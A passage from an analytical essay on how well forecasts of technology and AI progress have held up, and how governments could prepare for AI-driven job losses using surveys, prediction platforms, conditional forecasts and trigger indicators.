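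Kott and Perconti also give no naive baseline to compare their 0.76 with. Some of the forecasts contradicted each other. For example, one was that laser weapons would not be available on aircraft, and another was that an aircraft's laser would be able to destroy other aircraft. At least one forecast in any such pair has to be wrong, but the other has a good chance of being right. The study left out technologies that nobody predicted, an omission that Kott and Perconti call perhaps its most serious limitation. If the forecasters were right about 62 technologies but failed to predict another 60 important ones, they foresaw only about half of the important technologies.

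Albright had earlier also found that forecasts of information technology did better than others. Of the forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000, Albright judged about 80% of those on computers and communications correct, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Albright suggested that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow. That is a reason to take trends in AI capability seriously, but a weaker reason to trust forecasts of jobs, because Kott and Perconti tested whether a technology was ready, not how widely people used it.

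### Surveys of AI researchers, panels and scenarios

Researchers have asked AI experts directly when machines will match people. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) count twelve major surveys of experts and the public since 2006. They think most attempts to forecast AI progress have not been very effective, partly because the targets were vague. Their best counterexample is a 1995 textbook in which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extended the trend in chess programs' ratings and correctly predicted that a computer would reach world-champion level in 1997. Forecasters of "human-level AI" have no agreed measure of skill like chess ratings to extend.

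The best-known repeated survey is the one Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The table gives the years by which AI researchers, taken together, thought each event had a 50% chance of happening.

| Survey | Machines outperform people at every task | Machines could do every occupation |
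|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | late 2130s |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for tasks barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the next year. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, and the researchers had evidently not expected AI to improve so quickly. A government that based a plan on the 2022 date would have had to revise it a year later.

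The two columns are also hard to reconcile. If machines outperform people at every task in 2047, it's odd that they would need another 69 years to be able to do every occupation. The researchers may have been thinking of different obstacles when they read the second question. Whatever the reason, the wording changes the answer by more than news about AI did in any survey, so a reader shouldn't put much weight on an exact year.

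These surveys have an advantage over the Bureau's projections, because researchers who saw a break coming would give earlier dates. A change between editions is therefore some evidence of whether a break is coming, though nobody knows how strong. Part of any change may come from different people answering. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel by questioning the same group repeatedly, so it can also score each member as questions resolve.

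Prediction platforms build up a record faster. The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests between people and AI systems on questions that resolve within months. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. In spring 2025, the human forecasters had led by 20 points per question. Metaculus could measure this change as it happened because it scored many short-term questions, whereas a survey every five years would have missed most of it.

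A platform can break a long-term question into shorter ones, such as whether employment of customer service representatives will fall by another 5% next year, or whether an AI system will handle a given share of a large insurer's claims without human help. A good score on these questions shows that a forecaster understands the early steps, but it doesn't prove that they can forecast ten years ahead.

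Scenario reports such as the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* describe a break, which the Bureau's projections can't do, but they give no probabilities, so their publication is not evidence that a break is coming. They are useful for working out what a government would need if one came. The Forum could make its four scenarios scorable by giving each a probability and stating which statistics in 2030 would show that it had happened.

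### What the labour market shows now

Current studies find some effects on young workers but no sharp change in overall employment. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause, such as a weak economy.

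AI is improving much faster than these figures are changing. The top score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024 and reached 174 in November 2026.

One explanation is delay, since companies may need several years to reorganise their work and may stop hiring beginners before they lay anyone off. Another is that better test scores don't translate into fewer jobs, because people do things the tests leave out or because demand grows as work gets cheaper. The present data fit both explanations, but a pause in AI progress would distinguish them. If delay is the reason, the gap between exposed and other occupations should keep widening for some years during the pause as companies catch up with what AI can already do.

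### What a government could do

Governments can keep using the job reports to plan for a future in which technology progresses at its normal pace. For example, the Bureau projects that home care and nursing will need many more workers as the population ages, which helps anyone funding training places. The projections also provide a baseline for comparison. If exposed occupations shrink much faster than the Bureau projected, as they did in the year to May 2025, the assumption of normal progress may be failing.

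A government shouldn't use a projection to decide whether to prepare for a break, though. If an emergency scheme for laid-off workers cost $1 billion to prepare and would save $20 billion in a break, it would be worth preparing if the chance of a break were above 5%. A finance ministry that reads the Bureau's projection of 3.5% employment growth as a forecast may put that chance near zero and do nothing, even though the Bureau has provided no evidence about the chance of a break.

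Governments could also ask for forecasts that depend on what AI can do. For example, they could ask how much office employment will change by 2032 if, by the end of 2028, AI agents can complete a typical week of an office worker's tasks with few errors, and how much if they can't. Suppose a forecaster expects a fall of 20% in the first case and 4% in the second, and thinks the two are equally likely. Her overall forecast is a fall of 12%, which she doesn't expect in either case.

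Separate answers would also show why forecasters disagree. Someone who thinks capable agents are unlikely and someone who thinks companies will adopt them slowly may both forecast a fall of 6%, but they should react differently when a capable agent appears. The scorer would need to decide in advance how to test whether capable agents have appeared, and score only the forecasts for the case that occurred.

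The Bureau could publish an alternative projection with faster productivity growth in selected industries. It currently rejects such adjustments as "highly speculative". That is a good reason to keep them out of the main projection, but a weaker reason not to publish them separately with the assumptions clearly marked. Newspapers might report the alternative as a forecast, as they have done with other conditional figures. The Bureau would also have to drop its assumption of full employment from the alternative, or projected total employment would hardly change.

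Finally, a government could decide now which changes would make it act. Without a rule, officials can dismiss each bad figure as a blip until it's too late to prepare. The next table illustrates such a rule with existing US indicators. The thresholds are invented, and a government would need to test them against past data.

| Indicator | Latest figure | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Job growth in exposed occupations, compared with all jobs | 1 point lower, year to May 2025 | 3 points lower, two years in a row |
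| Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs, compared with their peers | 19% lower | 30% lower |
| Share of AI-using service firms around New York that laid off workers because of AI | 4% in August 2026 | 12% |

The New York series shows the risk of setting a threshold too low. It stood at 10% in August 2024 and 1% a year later, so a threshold of 8% would have caused a false alarm. If each of the three indicators had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, at least one would give a false alarm in 14% of years, and two or more would do so in fewer than 1%. A government could therefore order an investigation when one indicator passes its threshold and start paying for emergency measures when two do.

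The indicators aren't independent, because a recession could push all of them up at once. Comparing exposed occupations with others only partly solves this, since companies may cut office staff first in any downturn. The Bureau's yearly count is also slow to show sudden changes. It blends three years of surveys, so a sudden fall of 12% might look like only about 4% after a year. Monthly payroll records would show the fall sooner, so a government that wants early warning should use them wherever it can get them by occupation.
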